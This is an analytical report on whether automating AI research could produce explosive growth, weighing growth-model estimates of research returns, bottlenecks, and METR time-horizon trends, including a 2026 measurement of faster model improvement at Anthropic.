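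Between 1971 and 2014 research effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Density grew by about 35% a year throughout. So λ/β is 35/6.8, or about 5, and each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. Counting the relevant research more narrowly gives an 8-fold increase and a ratio of about 7, while counting it more broadly gives a 26-fold increase and a ratio of about 4.6.

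These figures don't give λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.2, and a lower λ would mean a proportionally lower β. With their values, the model predicts that if the industry had kept its research workforce at its 1971 size, chips would have become about a thousand times denser by 2014, instead of about three million times, and density would by then have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. A forecaster extending the line in 1971 would have been right about 2014 only because the industry kept expanding its research, which the chart of chip density didn't show.

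Chips were an unusually easy field by this measure. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, so doubling research effort brought only about 0.3 doublings of productivity. For corn, it brought about 0.2 doublings of yield or less. Output per researcher still fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, because chip research expanded so quickly and used up its easier ideas sooner.

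Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the working paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, the next one takes a chip from 32 million to 64 million times its original density, and *Must-Read* argues that no one should be surprised if this takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. That is a fair point about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways. But a forecaster who extends an exponential assumes that the doublings will continue, and so needs to know how many researchers they will take.

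### When the technology does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning the number of AI researchers that a given amount of computing power can run, and let C be the computing power available to run them. Research labour is then C·A. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = θ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation from the start of the report with p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. It also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder. If λ is greater than β, the first effect wins and growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, growth fades. (Yudkowsky's 2008 uploads are the case where λ is 1 and β is 0, which gives p = 2.)

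Suppose AI software efficiency has doubled every year in two possible histories, so their charts are identical. In one, the human research workforce doubled every 18 months, which implies a λ/β of 1.5. In the other, it had to double every nine months to achieve the same progress, which implies 0.75. AI systems then take over from the humans at the same pace of research, and computing power stays fixed. The table uses a λ of 0.6 for both.

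| Doublings of efficiency after the handover | Years if the old curve continues | Years if λ/β = 1.5 | Years if λ/β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 | 108 |

The old curve is too slow in one case and too fast in the other, and we can't tell from the curve which case applies. Before the handover, only the hiring figures distinguished the two cases. They would also be hard to tell apart right after it, since the first doubling takes about 11 months in one case and 13 in the other.

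Growth fades in the last column because computing power has stopped growing. If computing power kept growing as fast as the human workforce once had, growth with a ratio of 0.75 would settle into a new exponential four times as fast as the old one. For any ratio λ/β below 1, the feedback multiplies the steady growth rate by 1/(1 − λ/β). So a ratio below 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but not a large break from the trend.

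*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that chip design had feedback too. In AI, however, the research workforce itself would grow in proportion to the technology. Ord notes that the equation describes only an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with researchers becoming more numerous but no cleverer. The real process could therefore go faster if AI systems also raised their own intelligence.

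### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and 10% for the final training of its models. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

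The simplest way to include this is a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the inputs. Let E be the computing power for experiments and R the total research effort:

R = L^a · E^(1−a)

R then replaces L in Jones's equation. If a is ½ and E is fixed, each doubling of the number of researchers multiplies research effort by 1.41, however many there already are. The condition for acceleration becomes a·λ > β, so λ/β has to exceed 2 instead of 1. The fixed supply of experiments makes an explosion harder but does not cap research effort.

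Inputs often substitute for each other less well than this. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, and 0 if extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. At σ = ½, with equal weights, research effort is

R = 1 / (½/L + ½/E)

The table sets both inputs to 1 at the start and then adds researchers only.

| AI researchers | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, σ = ½ |
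|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |

With poor substitutes, research effort can never more than double. Suppose that λ/β is 3. In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth accelerates without end. With σ = ½, it accelerates only until the number of AI researchers has doubled, and then the growth rate falls. Eventually the laboratory, like a chip industry that had kept its 1971 workforce, still makes progress but more slowly every year.

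The two functions behave almost alike at first, so they are hard to tell apart using past data. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and experiments substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do.

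Training is another possible bottleneck. Many improvements to AI software help mainly when developers also train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise a model's ability only up to a limit set by the computing power used to train it. If that computing power stopped growing, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without making the models any more capable.

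### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have tried to measure λ/β for AI by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones. Two of the earlier estimates, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, come from Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on software-driven explosions. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two more for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

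| Estimate | What it is based on | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Doubling times in different areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
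| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Language models | About 1 | Not given |

An older estimate from computer chess, by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, was 0.83. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, of which AI can do only some. In Jones's simpler equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

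An explosion then requires AI to become more efficient fast enough, or a fixed amount of computing power will be spread over more and more tasks without adding any researchers. AI also has to take over new tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work will slow the whole process. The 1.07 in the table is for efficiency. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold.

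To estimate the spread to new tasks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when an AI system can complete it in half of its attempts. Under the model's assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. This gives a ratio of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and those shortages would make an explosion less likely. It also holds the total supply of computing power fixed, although growth in that supply would speed up progress.

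These estimates concern research that AI has largely taken over. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough while humans still do much of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. They find that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

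The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive when Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since the company's first coding agent. That works out at 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. They also expect the gain per point to increase as models take on more of the research, so it may not stay below the threshold.

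### How far could an explosion go?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already argued that the debate depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning whether an AI that uses its ability to improve itself gains enough to make a larger improvement next time. He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number was k, the average number of neutrons that eventually resulted from each neutron in the reactor. Each time the team pulled a control rod out another step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Someone who had only a chart of those levels would have expected the same after the next step.

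Fermi had calculated k and announced that this time the neutron level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. k was 1.0006, and growth was slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says nobody understands AI well enough to do a calculation like Fermi's, but he thinks we might still work out whether AI is above or below the threshold.

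He sets out an argument for each possibility:

- Below the threshold, ability rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units of ability, and reinvesting them raises the gain only to about 6.915.
- Just above it, AI makes the world economy grow faster, but gradually. The economy has been full of intelligent people reinvesting their discoveries for a long time, and its growth has stayed roughly exponential.
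- Far above it, an AI improves very quickly. Human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each large gain in intelligence, and people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

Yudkowsky's view is closest to the last of these. The evolutionary argument is weaker than the others as evidence about λ/β, since natural selection and engineers may face very different difficulties.

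*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for diminishing returns, but it lets progress in one field of research help the others and lets higher output fund more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so software doesn't have to pass the threshold alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but that is a large condition. Trammell and Korinek, who review growth models with advanced AI, are more cautious about automating research alone. They find that it would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it unless production is automated too.

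In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect such an explosion, because it requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, which he considers extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, that resources and physical laws impose limits, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

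Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, citing the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law, and that even mild diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. But the growth in research labour also compounds over those rounds, so what matters is which effect is larger. In chips, an 18-fold increase in effort went with a three-million-fold increase in density, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If AI software had the same ratio, it would be far above the threshold. The economy as a whole, at 0.3, would be far below it. Thorstad acknowledges that some arguments for an explosion already include diminishing returns, so showing that returns diminish isn't enough to refute those arguments.

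Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. rwallace's readers made the same argument about chip design, and the calculation with σ = ½ gave the same kind of ceiling. A ceiling prevents growth by many orders of magnitude, which he set out to dispute, but even a tenfold speed-up would be very large. Ord points out that it would fit ten years of progress at the old pace into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

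Thorstad relies on cases such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains, as evidence that intelligence grows slowly. But chess ratings are logarithmic. According to Ord, a steady rise in rating can equally be described as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. So we can't tell from the chess record whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially, and the record supports Felten's example of slow self-improvement less well than it seemed to.

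Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies, in what may be his best point, that one comparison from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns will hold up over many later rounds. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, which is that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes how the relationship continues outside that range. The same applies to every estimate of λ/β in the table.

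### Can the model produce any answer?

One objection to a model with this many adjustable numbers is that its builder can make it predict anything. Nordhaus's two-cause model of technology costs justifies the worry, because it fitted the past well and then forecast badly. The predictions here also depend heavily on the numbers chosen. Estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient run from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10-fold a year, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples every year, the first figure gives a λ/β of about 0.4, at which the model predicts that growth will fade, and the second gives about 2.1, at which it predicts that growth will explode.

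Still, the simple model has fewer free parameters than it seems to. Predicting whether growth will accelerate requires only the ratio of λ and β, not their separate values or θ, and that ratio comes from two measurable growth rates. Data can also contradict the model. If research didn't get harder (β = 0) and λ were 1, the 18-fold rise in chip research would have made density grow 18 times faster. It didn't, so Bloom and colleagues reject that version. Yudkowsky proposed that everyone in the debate write down the returns they assume and state which alternatives history rules out.

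The complaint is more accurate about bottlenecks. Tadepalli lets σ vary from 0 to 0.83, almost the whole range for poor substitutes, because the evidence hardly narrows it. Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are, and for AI research all three are uncertain. Predicting the date of an explosion from such a model relies heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

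Some of these numbers could be measured. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. According to Tadepalli, the most useful number is the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient. None of the random draws in the slowest fifth for this rate led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

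## Do recent AI measurements follow an exponential or a faster curve?

If AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, their abilities should be rising faster than the older trend. A faster rise wouldn't prove that this feedback caused it, since developers could also have spent more or found a better training method.

The best-known record of those abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the length of a task is a good predictor of whether an AI system will complete it. The AI systems of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take a human expert less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

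### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.
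3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, which is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h the chance is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR plots h against each model's release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. The agent usually finishes much faster. It also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, so two hours is roughly how long a new hire would take.

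In March 2025, METR found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### The doubling time gets shorter

By August 2025 the pace seemed to be picking up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

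METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time on each set and shows where each trend would lead by the end of 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 on the new ones.

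| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 197 days | 22 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 45 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 124 hours |

The choice of starting year matters most, but changing the tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, without any change in the models. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (The top figure hardly moved because METR didn't retest models from before 2023 and reused their old scores.)

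*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months. The update again added much longer tasks, so the faster doubling reflects changes in the test as well as in AI.

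### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, had to decide which trend to extend on 14 January 2026, when predicting the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of that year. The record was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster than that trend, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

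In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the time horizon at that point was more than 100 hours. At the older trend's rate of doubling every seven months, 12 hours would grow to about 32 in ten months.

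Cotra gave too much weight to the long-run trend. Extrapolating from the doubling time since 2024, which was already visible in January, gives a forecast of about 62 hours. But few models had come out since 2024, and forecasts from short records have larger errors, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows for technology costs. Cotra could not tell from the chart whether the faster stretch was a new trend or a lucky run.

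### How wide are the error bars?

METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

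The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. In the January set, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more raised a model's horizon considerably. Many of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do.

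Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) redid the analysis with uncertain times instead of fixed ones, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

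An error in measured task length would change the slope of the trend if it grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, when growth in minutes per year stops rising, was 6 June 2025. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at that point. METR estimated horizons of 90 to 110 minutes for leading models from around that date, so the curve would level off between three and four hours.

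Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already passed that level. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the preprint's date, and the bottom of that model's range is above five hours.

The S-curve had looked good partly because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they measured errors in minutes. A 10% error on a 173-minute horizon therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on a five-minute horizon, so the score depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores aren't directly comparable.

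They also proposed a model that splits ability into two parts and multiplies them together. One is the basic skill that a language model gets mainly from training on large amounts of text. The other is the reasoning ability it gets from training to work through a problem in writing before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of several such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, METR's straight line reflects a series of breakthroughs and will end if they stop.

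The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic skill and June 2026 for reasoning. After its inflection point, an S-curve can at most double, so progress should have slowed visibly in the second half of 2026. Instead, the doubling time in November was 3.6 months, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. This is weaker evidence than the failure of the simple S-curve, because METR's tests are least reliable for the newest models.

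The dates from Ge and colleagues' fit were wrong, but the mechanism may still be right. Reasoning may have had more room to improve than the fit suggested, or a newer method may have taken over. METR had declined to use an S-curve because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, and their own fit also proved fragile.

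### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most careful test of the curve's shape is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April. It used four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

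Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line means task length grew exponentially, and a curve that steepens means it grew faster than exponentially.

| Curve | What it means for the length of tasks |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential growth |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Exponential growth at two rates, with a possible jump between them |
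| A line with at most one bend | Exponential growth whose rate may change once |
| A line with a logarithmic term | The growth rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | The growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Double exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch then ran hindcasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest models' results, predicted the later results, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons, and up to dates between June 2024 and January 2025 for the other measures. Epoch calculated errors for forecasts of several lengths. It had decided beforehand to use six-month forecasts as the main test, because the record was too short for much longer ones.

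Epoch prepared each series in four ways to check that the results didn't depend on how it chose the data. One version included only models that set a record, one included the main numbered releases of three companies, and two used the best available score on each day. Epoch also removed single models or blocks of days to see whether this changed which curve fit best.

Three of the four measures sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single line fit best. This may be because companies have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of task, but WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

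Epoch is cautious about attributing the speedup to reasoning models, because companies also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, at around the same time. All of these changes came within a few months, so Epoch can't separate their effects in the data. The three measures that sped up also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

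Several of the other rising curves did almost as well as the two lines on each measure. For example, suppose task lengths double every eight months for two years and every four months for the next two. A forecaster who doesn't know about the break could fit a quadratic to the number of doublings over those four years, and it would stay close to both lines.

| Year | Doublings on the two lines | Doublings on the quadratic | Ratio of the two task lengths |
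|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 (end of data) | 9 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 4.5 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 18 | 23.3 | 40 |

The exponential and faster-than-exponential forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 six months after the data end, and by a factor of 40 after three years. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so we could hardly distinguish the two curves with a measurement at six months. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of information technology data, which two joined exponentials and a hyperbola fitted about equally well.

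Task length has grown faster than a single exponential since 2023, but its growth may have been exponential both before and after reasoning models arrived. Epoch's two lines imply that the new pace will last until something else changes, whereas the quadratic and the steeper curves imply that growth will keep accelerating. To draw the two lines, Epoch had to know which models were reasoning models, and no curve fitted to 2023 models would have predicted their arrival.

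### The shape depends on the scale

As with chess ratings, whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Epoch's mathematics index uses a standard statistical model of test scores, in which an AI's chance of answering a question correctly depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the AI's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how well the question separates strong AIs from weak ones. METR's formula has the same form if ability is the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length. If ability rises by the same amount every year, progress is a straight line on such an index, but the time horizon in hours grows exponentially.

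Rescaling the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into an exponential, so asking whether progress is exponential makes sense only if there is some reason to prefer one unit. Hours of human work have an obvious practical meaning, but doubling a task's length may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that it does. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

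The recent acceleration looks larger when the difficulty of each doubling is taken into account. On METR's figures, the leading time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 174 days, mostly through the range where doublings are easier. It then rose to 320 minutes by November 2025, doubling about every 113 days, through a range where each doubling is harder.

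The opposite may happen with very long tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them separately. Cotra suspects that most projects of many months are largely collections of shorter tasks. If they consisted entirely of such tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a software project of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. A reader of a post by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, similarly objected that a junior programmer who can handle tasks of several weeks can't necessarily run a project of several years.

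Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows how the choice of index can affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. In spring 2026, Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, making about six months of progress in two. Outside estimates on Epoch's index put the model roughly on trend. Todd thought the two indices might contain different benchmarks. A reader replied that both results came from Anthropic's scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the same data showed an acceleration at Anthropic but a continuation of the existing trend for the industry. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have caught up.

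### Do benchmark curves describe real work?

All of these curves come from benchmarks, mostly sets of tidy tasks that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared these curves with figures OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on the work their employees give to AI. Naam used horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter than those at 50% (for Opus 4.6, Todd gives about one hour at 80%). METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models directly, so Naam estimated those models' horizons from ECI scores.

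For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, gave figures more than 110 times as long. Naam also estimated that the leading model on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These two ratios are larger partly because they compare each company's models with the best model from any company.

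METR had warned of a gap like this. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The gap alone also doesn't show that growth is slower. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace, so if the factor stayed constant, real work would follow the same exponential 18 months later. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark forecasts implied. A widening gap would mean a slower trend in real work, but the evidence covers four months at one company.

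Naam lists three other objections from critics: the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data, and some of the employees' tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of tasks were impossible, perhaps because the AI lacked access to a file, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80%. But impossible tasks would lower the measured level at every date, so they don't obviously explain slow growth.

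METR tried to test judgment more directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that a computer can't easily check, such as choosing what to study next.

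Models are improving at this work too. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But these ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or tell whether the improvement was exponential. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

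## Did either kind of forecast foresee the speed-up measured in 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, a fairly direct test of the claim that a fitted trend already includes feedback. Anthropic's engineers were using AI coding tools before late 2025, so a line fitted to that period already reflects the tools' help. If the feedback had stayed in balance with the difficulty of the work, the models should have kept improving at the old rate. METR concluded that they were probably improving about twice as fast as that.

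### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees would in that time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

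The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that scores had been rising by about 15 points a year.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
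| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption can give results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

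METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

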